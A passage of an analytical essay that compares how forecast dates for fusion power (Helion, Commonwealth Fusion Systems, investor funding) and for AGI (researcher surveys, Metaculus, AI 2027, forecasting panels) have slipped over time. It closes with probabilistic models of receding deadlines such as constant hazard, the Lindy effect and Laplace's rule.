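Helion's statements about its 2028 date weakened during 2026. In February Kirtley still spoke of "getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028", as quoted in POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. In the spring he said that Helion was on track but added, "I worry about it". The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reported that Helion had not yet constructed the building to house the plant. That summer Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs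 director, told a conference, "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028."

*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now says on the site that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028" but doesn't define "initial operations". Full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

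Siebens's remark is probably the least important part of the story. The original announcement allowed a year for the ramp-up, so full output was already likely to come in 2029, and that date has moved by a year at most. The disappearance of the word "electricity" matters more. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". It is unclear whether Orion must also supply any power by then, since a fusion plant can be connected to the grid and only draw electricity from it. Neither company would comment. Helion has not openly abandoned its goal of supplying Microsoft in 2028, and was defending it to journalists that same month.

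### From "net electricity" to "electricity from fusion"

Helion also weakened its goal for Polaris, from producing net electricity to demonstrating "electricity from fusion". The two can be very different because Helion's design recovers most of the electricity it puts into each pulse.

Suppose, to use round numbers, that the machine puts 100 units of electricity into a pulse and gets 95 back even if no fusion takes place. If fusion raises the recovered amount to 96, the machine has made electricity from fusion, but it has still lost 4 units. Fusion has to add more than 5 units before the pulse makes a profit. In general, for net electricity,

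electricity added by fusion > (1 − fraction recovered) × electricity put in.

Even that leaves out the pumps, controls and other equipment a power plant has to run. "Electricity from fusion" requires only that the left-hand side be greater than zero.

Helion says on its website that "net electricity" was poorly defined and "created more confusion than clarity". The complaint has some merit, because a company could claim net electricity for a single pulse while ignoring the electricity used by the rest of the building. But Helion could have published a definition and kept the goal. Instead, it chose a goal that is much easier to meet. Neuhauser points out that the old term is common in the industry and has a plain meaning.

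The weaker wording also predates the controversy. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression*, a January 2025 paper about Helion's machines, describes the next prototype's goal as "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Plasma physicists could have noticed the change then, a few weeks after the 2024 deadline passed. The public had less chance to notice it, and in February 2026 a photo caption in POWER still described net electricity as part of the purpose of Polaris.

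### Can the machine work?

Two papers published in 2026 question whether Helion's approach can produce net electricity at all. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas argued that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he said he was on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general.

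*The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), which appears to be his paper, describes the difficulty. Most of the magnetic energy fills the empty space around the plasma and never heats the fuel. The machine therefore has to put in and recover a lot of electricity for a modest amount of fusion, and losing even a small percentage of that electricity can exceed what fusion adds. According to the paper's calculations, the plasma would also have to hold its heat for more than a hundredth of a second if the magnetic field peaks below 25 tesla.

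Helion replied that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than historical estimates suggest. Efficiency is the right quantity to argue about, because in the example above, raising the recovered share from 95% to 99% would cut the fusion needed by a factor of five. But if fusion output were a hundred times too low, the machine would have to recover 99.95%. Good engineering might make up for a modest shortfall, but it is very unlikely to make up for one of several orders of magnitude.

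Kirtley and Milroy (2023) set out the physics of Helion's design in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*. The pressure of the plasma balances the pressure of the magnetic field, which can hold only so much. Electrons use up part of that pressure without fusing, and hot electrons also lose energy as X-rays, so Helion wants its fuel nuclei to be much hotter than its electrons. The German physicist Karl Lackner and his colleagues found that this temperature difference probably won't last in a power plant, because the nuclei pass their heat to the electrons too quickly. Helion says it can produce the fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool.

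Outsiders cannot settle the dispute with what Helion has published. An electrical engineer who posts as "sdg" on a fusion forum defends the company in *Response to Lackner et. al. 2026 critique of Kirtley 2023*, but accepts that the temperature difference disappears in about half a millisecond. He thinks most of the useful fusion happens within that time, and he complains that Lackner ignores the recovery of electricity. But he has no experience in fusion, checked his calculations with chatbots and calls part of his own analysis speculation. George Tynan, a plasma physicist at the University of California, San Diego, told The Spokesman-Review that he is sceptical because of the lack of transparency.

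Helion (2026) announced on 13 February that Polaris had become the first privately developed machine to demonstrate measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, and that its plasma had reached 150 million degrees, up from 100 million in the previous prototype. This answers the old charge that Helion had produced no fusion worth mentioning, but not the criticisms from Nicolas or Lackner, because "measurable" fusion can release only a tiny fraction of the energy put in, and deuterium and tritium fuse more easily than Helion's intended fuel. The company says it needs 250 to 300 million degrees for commercial operation.

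### Who kept paying?

The best figure for Helion's total funding is $1.5 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the separate amounts reported. Published totals range from $1 billion to more than $1.5 billion, mostly because journalists wrote them at different times. Helion had raised more than $570 million by 2023 and added $425 million in January 2025, bringing the total to about $1 billion, the figure The Spokesman-Review still gave in spring 2026. Helion raised another $465 million in June, then put its total at $1.5 billion and its value at $15.5 billion. In September, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported another $35 million.

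The January 2025 money came within weeks of the missed deadline for net electricity. The last $35 million became public on 15 September 2026, a week after Neuhauser's report, although the investors may have decided earlier. In October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* that Helion might also receive $175 million in federal money to develop semiconductors that can handle its huge electrical pulses. The award was not yet final, and it would pay for chips, which have other uses, so it is weak evidence of official confidence in fusion by 2028.

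Helion's early dates surely helped it raise money. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation, notes that a fusion company struggles to attract investors if it cannot show a clear route to revenue. An unnamed fusion executive told the Financial Times that some companies invent their promised electricity prices to keep their research funded.

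Helion gave the nearest date but did not raise the most money. By January 2025 Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised more than $2 billion and TAE more than $1.3 billion, according to GeekWire, while Helion had raised about $1 billion. Commonwealth had offered investors a power plant in fifteen years. An early date may matter most to a company with an unusual design and little published evidence, because it has fewer other ways to attract investors.

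Altman is the most prominent person to have forecast both fusion and AGI. He provided $375 million of Helion's 2021 funding round. In 2022 he predicted that by 2024 Helion would "resolve all questions needed to design a mass-producible fusion generator", and that did not happen. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that "fusion's gonna work" and that he expected Helion to show it within a few years.

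Altman chaired Helion's board until he resigned from it in March 2026, according to GeekWire's *Helion hits $15.5B valuation with $465M in new cash* (2026). He remains chief executive of OpenAI and a major investor in Helion. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, he disclosed that he owns about a third of Helion. That share is worth roughly $5 billion on paper at the June valuation. OpenAI has reportedly explored buying power from Helion, though Altman said he took no part in those talks.

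Altman's missed fusion forecast is only slight evidence about his AI forecasts, since he runs OpenAI but only invested in Helion. It better illustrates that people who forecast a technology often own part of it. An investor in his position gains from other people's confidence in the technology long before anyone can check the forecast.

### A plant date that has held

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an MIT spinoff, has a more respectable record. It is building a tokamak called SPARC that relies on the same physics as ITER but uses stronger magnets, so it can be about 24 feet across instead of 100. CFS expects SPARC to release much more energy than the plasma absorbs. It originally planned to have the machine ready in 2025, but the date had moved to 2026 when Becker wrote in May 2025 and is now 2027.

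Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of CFS, said in 2018 that the company could put fusion power on the grid in fifteen years (by about 2033). CFS has stayed close to that date. In 2025 Brandon Sorbom, its chief science officer, wrote that no basic reason prevents commercial fusion within ten years. This isn't quite a forecast, but if treated as one it implies a date of 2035, a slip of two years in seven. Helion's dates slipped more than three times as fast between 2014 and 2021.

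SPARC's delays make the power plant's steady date less reassuring. CFS once had about eight years between SPARC and the plant and now has about six, so it can keep the plant's date only by doing the remaining work faster than it planned. That work includes building a plant with a breeding blanket, which SPARC lacks. SPARC will also run for no more than about 30 seconds at a time, because the heat from longer runs would overwhelm its magnets.

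Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments take 10 to 15 years from starting up to getting close to their best performance. TFTR, JET and NIF each took 13 or 14 years. If SPARC starts in 2027 and takes ten years, it will reach its best results in 2037, after CFS's power plant was supposed to open. CFS may well be quicker, since it can use what physicists learned from the earlier machines and doesn't need SPARC's best result before it builds a plant. But none of the companies' timetables includes such a long period of improvement.

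CFS's claims have also been easier to check. The company published the physics behind SPARC in a set of peer-reviewed papers in 2020. In 2023, the US Department of Energy chose it as one of eight companies for a programme that pays out only after a company meets agreed technical milestones. Both make it harder for CFS to redefine a goal quietly, because outsiders have the original in writing.

Neither the public payments nor Helion's contract with Microsoft can explain why CFS chose a distant date, since Mumgaard gave his fifteen years before either existed. The public payments are also small. The programme began with $46 million for all eight companies, far less than a single large private funding round raises. Helion's contract might impose more discipline, because Kirtley says the company must pay penalties if it is late. Nobody outside the two companies knows how large the penalties are.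 Microsoft says it has other ways to power its data centres, so it can wait if Helion is late.

Publication has also affected whether outsiders can judge Helion's claims. Lackner could criticise Helion's assumption about temperatures because Kirtley and Milroy had published it in a journal. Helion had not released the details of its system for recovering electricity, so Becker found no expert willing to judge it.

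### A hype cycle without the fall

Investors put $3.3 billion into private fusion companies in 2025, a record, and $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These figures come from the data company PitchBook by way of the Financial Times, and they mean that the monthly rate rose by about 70%. Stanciuc (2026), in *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, put the total raised over the years at more than $13 billion by June 2026. In 2023 it had been about $5 billion. (*Cracks are starting to form on fusion energy's funding boom*, an article from spring 2026, gives only $1.6 billion for the previous twelve months, so the totals depend heavily on who is counting.)

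The consulting firm Gartner popularized the term "hype cycle" for a pattern in which expectations for a technology rise to an inflated peak, fall into disillusionment when it disappoints, and recover more slowly as people learn what it can do. Private fusion has had the inflated expectations and the disappointments, but not a lasting fall in funding. Funding fell for a while after 2021, when CFS alone raised $1.8 billion, but recovered to new records just after Helion missed its most prominent deadline.

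Part of the explanation is that some of the money goes to newcomers, which have no missed deadlines to explain. The number of private fusion companies has doubled in five years to more than 50. Inertia Enterprises, which wants to turn NIF's laser method into a power plant, raised $450 million in February 2026, about an eighth of the sector's total for those eight months. Investors also had new reasons for optimism that newcomers could point to, including NIF's ignition in 2022 and the demand for electricity from AI data centres.

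This explanation must be incomplete, because Helion's investors kept funding the company. They may have cared less about the date than the publicity suggested. A venture investor who thinks a company has a one-in-twenty chance of transforming the energy industry can reasonably buy shares at the right price, and a three-year delay only slightly changes that calculation. Rising investment is therefore poor evidence that investors believe the published dates.

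The peak of the hype cycle may still be to come, but a theory that allows the peak to fall in any year does not predict much. The pattern so far looks more like Congress's response to slipping dates in the 1970s, and an end to the rush to build data centres might affect private investors much as cheap oil affected Congress.

In a 2026 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, 32 of 45 respondents said they could supply commercial power by 2040. Scientists outside the companies are much more cautious. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but he told the Financial Times that he expects about ten years of testing after that and a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, doesn't expect fusion to join the energy mix until the last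 decade of the century. Both men work for public programmes that compete with the companies for attention, and their forecasts differ by about forty years.

One expert warned the Financial Times of a "Theranos moment" for fusion, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Theranos, a Californian company, raised nearly a billion dollars for a blood test that did not work. Jassby had made the same comparison in 2019 and predicted that investors in the worst fusion ventures would recover at most a cent on the dollar. Seven years later, Helion's investors have a large profit on paper, but it depends on a valuation that is itself a forecast of how the company will do.

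The comparison to Theranos is unfair as an accusation of fraud, on the evidence so far. Theranos gave patients test results while hiding that its machines were unreliable. Fusion companies have no working product to misrepresent in that way, and everyone can see that they are not supplying electricity. The expert in the Financial Times seems to have meant something milder, that trust will collapse when physics prevents companies from keeping their exaggerated promises.

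Such a collapse would now affect more people than in 2019. The companies are moving from laboratory experiments to prototype plants that cost billions, and they are seeking some of the money from governments, institutional investors and the stock market. According to *Cracks are starting to form on fusion energy’s funding boom*, TAE and General Fusion both plan to merge with listed companies. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, but small shareholders and taxpayers may react worse to a missed date, and they are unlikely to distinguish the company that missed it from the rest of the field.

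## Have AGI forecasts slipped in the same way?

AI researchers began predicting dates before fusion researchers did. In 1950, five years before Homi Bhabha's speech in Geneva, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer could convince about 30% of its judges that it was human. Dozens of people have since predicted when AI will match human abilities in general, and enough of their dates have passed to compare their record with that of fusion forecasters.

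### Always fifteen to twenty-five years away

AI has its own version of the fusion joke, in which human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim on 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, much as Takeda and colleagues later did for fusion.

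The predictions fit the joke fairly well, with 34 of the 95, or 36%, placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work sound important but is too distant to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. That theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

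They had expected the forecasts to be poor anyway. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback. Many of them also assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without showing that it needed no new ideas. New ideas are harder to predict than the time a known amount of work will take, which project managers can estimate. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem.

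Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', came from a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They had read one column as recording whether a person was an expert, but it apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

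Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. He found that 54% of AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The overall figure was again 36%, but for a range of about fifteen years instead of ten, so the predictions were less tightly clustered than they had first appeared.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked like all the rest, so the newer ones probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in every decade people spread their predictions evenly over 10, 20 and 30 years. Many of the long predictions are not due yet, so the ones that have failed by now should be shorter on average than the full set. If the two groups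 look the same, the newer predictions must differ from the old ones.

### A slip rate for the old record

A more direct test is whether the predicted wait changed over time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates, survey results and statements about narrower kinds of AI from the collection, and added some predictions it knew of. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 predictions. The median wait was 30 years, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13.

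A correlation that close to zero implies a slip rate of roughly 1, as in the fusion joke. The median predicted date was 2024 in predictions made before 2000 and 2042 in later ones. A few extremely distant predictions make a more exact slip rate meaningless, and most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another. Still, this part of the AGI record looks the most like fusion's.

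The earliest predictions were the worst. All six from before 1980 had waits shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The few AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988.

But these forecasts came from people who chose to announce a date. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues. According to AI Impacts, their median forecast was fifty years, which would be the early 2020s. The figure is rough, because Michie apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that most researchers at the time were much less optimistic than those who were quoted.

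AI Impacts found a similar difference in later decades, when the dates forecast in surveys were roughly ten years later than those in public statements by similar people. Takeda and colleagues took their fusion forecasts from published texts, so those forecasts could easily have the same bias.

### The researchers' date moves earlier

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times using nearly identical questions. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a demanding definition of AGI because it includes physical work. The medians in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

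| Survey | Median date | Years away | Slip rate since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 37 | −0.3 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | About −10 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | About −4 |

Over the whole period, the forecast date for AGI moved earlier by more than two years per calendar year. The fusion record shows nothing similar. Even in fusion's best recent decade, the average forecast date stayed the same.

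The date researchers forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved twelve years earlier in about fifteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, in November 2022. The release very likely had some effect on the forecast, although the surveys can't separate it from other causes.

The respondents changed too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at two large machine-learning conferences, while the 2023 survey went to authors at six publication venues. The number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Some of the jump in the forecast could therefore come from asking different people. The later move from 2047 to 2042 is harder to explain this way, because the December 2024 survey also drew on six venues.

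The December 2024 survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts used 1,580 of the responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were also 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026. The survey therefore gives a good idea of what academic AI researchers thought at the end of 2024, but no information about their views on later systems.

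### The same researchers, 56 years apart

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though they suspect that the definitions and the wording of the questions contribute.

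The difference was even greater in 2023, when the date for every occupation was 2116. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast should add that a similar question produced a date at the end of the century. The surveys are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

The surveys are a better guide to the direction of opinion, because a wording flaw repeated in each survey can distort every date without creating a trend. The date for every occupation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, and it moved 66 years earlier in less than two and a half years.

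Each survey respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that to get a single median, an analyst has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the shift from 2022 to 2023 as thirteen years, one more than the medians in the table. The one-year difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to give much weight to small movements between surveys.

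### Metaculus goes both ways

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. In 2020, the forecast date for one of them, the arrival of the "first general AI system", was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By 31 August 2025, it was July 2032. The date moved about thirty years earlier in roughly five years, an even faster shift than in the researchers' surveys.

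The forecast arrival date then stopped moving earlier. On 26 July 2026 it was October 2032, three months later than the forecast from eleven months before, which is a slip rate of about 0.3. The wait still shortened, from 6.9 years to 6.2.

The date for the easier question, about "weakly general AI", slipped further, from April 2027 to August 2028 over the same eleven months. That slip rate of about 1.5 is higher than the fusion joke's, so the wait grew from about 1.6 years to 2.1.

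It is odd that the easier goal slipped by sixteen months while the harder one slipped by three. One possible explanation is that the easier question requires a single system to pass a short list of particular tests. If nobody runs one of those tests on a suitable system, the date has to move later even if AI is improving quickly. The harder question also has particular tests, including assembling a model car, but such a delay matters less with six years left. Neither rate alone is strong evidence, because eleven months is a short period and Metaculus forecasts can rise and fall with the news.

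### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Journalists often treated 2027 as the group's firm prediction and reported the group's later dates as a slip in the forecast.

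The forecasts moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and about 2030 by November. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from early 2026, sets out the group's old and new dates side by side and repeats that nobody can confidently predict a specific year.

The group also complained that several newspapers had compared the wrong numbers. The newspapers compared 2027, which had been the group's modal forecast (the single most likely year), with the new model's median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecast with a long tail of late possibilities has a median well after its mode, so comparing the two can suggest a slip of several years even when the forecast hasn't changed.

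Early in 2026 the group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the events described were on schedule, but the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This calculation is crude because, in the scenario, progress accelerates once AI takes over the research.

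Kokotajlo and two colleagues then brought their dates forward again in April 2026, as evidence came in that AI systems were completing longer tasks sooner than expected. We would expect people responding to evidence to revise their forecasts often and in both directions. But frequent revisions also make it harder to hold forecasters accountable for any one forecast, since there is always a newer one. The group avoids most of this problem by keeping its old dates public, which Helion did not do when it changed the wording on its website.

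### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of forecasting other subjects. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

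The definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could do the work of an ordinary accountant, programmer or lawyer would not qualify, even though it might already have transformed all three professions.

The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. If 2050 marks the halfway point of that 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it must reach 50% later. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that the panel is more sceptical than the headline date suggests.

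Careful wording doesn't always prevent confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI outperforming any human software engineer and compressing years of research into days or weeks. A commenter on the announcement argued that this summary significantly misreported the answers to that question.

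### How a definition creates a slip

The gap between 2042 and 2050 comes from different people answering different questions, so it doesn't show that anyone has changed their forecast. Forecasts made at different times can differ for the same reason.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in 2016 and got a date of 2061. If we take 2045 as the earlier date, the forecast seems to have slipped by 16 years in three or four, which is at least four years per calendar year and would be faster than any slippage in the fusion record.

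But the two surveys used the same name for different things. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second goal is much harder, so we would expect a later date for it, and forecasts may not have slipped at all. Changing the definition can also hide a slip. Forecasters who expected every task by 2045 and now expect most professions by 2045 can claim that their date has held, although they have in effect dropped their original forecast.

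Even specialists confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly attributes the easier definition to the AI Impacts surveys when it discusses how much the wording affects the answers. A 2019 survey also changed the definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable, so the 2019 survey is not among the four in the table.

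The choice of people matters at least as much. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 22% said that it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and some respondents may have taken part because they had strong opinions. But if even a fifth of researchers believe AGI already exists, a median arrival date can't mean the same thing to all of them.

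The AI Impacts forecasts are also conditional, because respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption. This condition is much milder than those on fusion forecasts. The American plan of 1976 needed budgets that Congress never provided, whereas AI researchers have had more money than almost anyone expected. The condition could start to matter if governments restricted AI development, because it is unclear whether respondents would count that as a disruption.

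### Too slow on the benchmarks

Most of the dates forecast for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasters were right. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner, and unlike fusion forecasts, many of them have predicted slower progress than occurred.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than predicted, though later scores could be lower because the benchmark's problems change over time. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had found the same pattern in a September 2025 paper.

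Forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that can take mathematicians days to solve. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025.

People who expected AGI soon did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is modest evidence for the short forecasts. Many of the respondents worked in AI and followed the benchmarks closely, and they could predict next year's scores without knowing which score, if any, amounts to AGI.

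Progress toward fusion's intermediate goals, such as breakeven in tokamaks and ignition at NIF, has usually been slower than forecast, while recent AI progress has been faster than forecast.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fusion dates came from people building the machines, while most of the AI forecasts came from surveys of people not building the systems. Builders have reasons to be optimistic, and Gary Marcus was referring to them when he complained of 25 years of promises. A fair test would compare the AI companies' own predictions with those of the fusion laboratories. Among the forecasters here, the AI Futures Project comes closest because it published a detailed schedule in advance, and progress has been slower than its measurable predictions.

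### How much like fusion?

AGI forecasts most resemble fusion forecasts in the public predictions made up to about 2012. For decades, those forecasters predicted that human-level AI was roughly the same number of years away, and the earliest of them were badly wrong. The LessWrong author's claim that people had been consistently overoptimistic about thinking machines fairly describes those who made public promises. It is less fair to Michie's colleagues, whose fifty-year forecast was longer than many that AI researchers gave forty years later.

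The resemblance then ends, because the dates in the repeated surveys and on Metaculus moved closer to the present. This shift doesn't make the forecasts accurate. If 2042 turns out to be right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were 19 years too late. But the researchers of 2023 may have overreacted to chatbots, in which case their successors will have to choose a later date, and the record will start to look more like fusion's again.

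The nearest dates show small signs of this. Kokotajlo's median and Metaculus's date for weakly general AI both slipped faster than one year per year for a while, while Metaculus's more distant date barely moved. In private fusion, Helion's near dates have similarly slipped much faster than the distant one from Commonwealth Fusion Systems. People who name a close date have less room for error and have to revise it sooner, so a reader who follows only the nearest forecasts will see more slipping than there has been across the field.

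## What does a receding date say about the next forecast?

For decades, public forecasts put human-level AI about the same number of years away, much as earlier forecasts had for fusion power plants. A predicted date can recede because forecasters were too hopeful, as sceptics usually conclude, but it can also recede when nobody has made a mistake. Whether to trust the next date therefore depends on why the earlier ones moved.

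### Waiting for an atom to decay

Suppose fusion power has a 1 in 30 chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited (a constant hazard). The expected wait is then 30 years, and if no plant arrives this year, it will still be 30 years next year. A forecaster who knew the odds would say "thirty years" every time, so the predicted date would slip by one year per year even though the forecasts were unbiased.

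A commenter on LessWrong compared fusion to an atom of promethium-145, which is also always about 25 years from decaying, on average. Half of such atoms decay within about 17.7 years, so the average wait is about 25.5 years, and an atom that has already lasted a century still has the same average wait.

Another commenter objected that physicists expect this of atoms. If physicists had instead predicted a fixed time for a sample to decay, then kept postponing it without changing their theory, the commenter said, there would be reason to worry about physics. That is a fair criticism of most fusion forecasters, who gave dates rather than annual odds. A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster should say. If fusion has a 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year, for example, it has a 29% chance of arriving within ten years and a 13% chance of taking more than sixty.

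The long wait for fusion is unlikely under this model, but not extremely so. The chance of seventy years without a plant is (29/30)⁷⁰, or a little over 9%. With a yearly chance of 1 in 20, which would match the twenty-year targets that governments have often set, the chance of such a wait falls to under 3%. It would be a mistake to count each missed date as further evidence, because the single fact that no plant exists in 2026 makes all of them wrong.

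Unlike an atom, which can decay at any time, a fusion plant has to be built before it can open, so odds of 1 in 30 that one opens next year are much too high. A constant hazard describes the wait for a missing idea better than the wait for a construction project.

### When nobody knows the odds

In practice nobody knows the annual odds either. Suppose people initially thought fusion was equally likely to be easy, with a 1 in 10 chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected wait was 55 years, the average of 10 years if fusion is easy and 100 if it is hard. After twenty years of failure, the chance that fusion is easy has dropped to 13%, and the expected wait has grown to another 88 years. After seventy years it is almost 100. Over the first twenty years, the expected date moves back about 2.7 years for every year that passes, even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

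The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last a long time more. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) found that a constant hazard is enough to produce it, as long as we are uncertain how large that hazard is, though people often assume the hazard must decline with age. Ord's reasoning also applies to an unsolved problem, which "lasts" until somebody solves it.

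Turchi's rule, that the wait always equals the age of the programme, fits this pattern. Turchi calls fusion a self-similar problem, in which the only time scale is the time already spent. Suppose the annual chance of success is 1 divided by the number of years spent so far, and keeps falling as those years add up. Then

chance of arrival within the next m years = m ÷ (years so far + m).

This reaches one half when m equals the years so far, which is Turchi's rule.

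The formula also appears in Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its present age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for ignoring other time scales. A new theatre production, for example, may close after its first reviews or when its star tires of the part. Fusion has its own time scales, such as the decade or more a large experiment needs to approach its best performance.

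Turchi's rule also describes promises, and the people making them were probably not calculating how much their past failures should lengthen the wait. Published targets mostly stayed 20 to 40 years away, which looks more like a constant chance of arrival each year. Turchi now says a commercially viable reactor could be more than fifty years away.

### Laplace's rule for fusion and AI

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way to estimate the odds of something when we know only how often it has happened. His rule of succession treats every probability as equally likely at the start and then updates on the record. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and

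chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1).

After 70 years without fusion power, the chance of getting it in the next ten is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so AGI also has 70 failed years and the same 12% chance. Counting from 1951, when Lyman Spitzer began fusion research at Princeton, lowers fusion's chance only to 11.6%. We therefore can't tell from elapsed time alone which technology is nearer, and a one-in-eight chance within a decade is too high to dismiss either.

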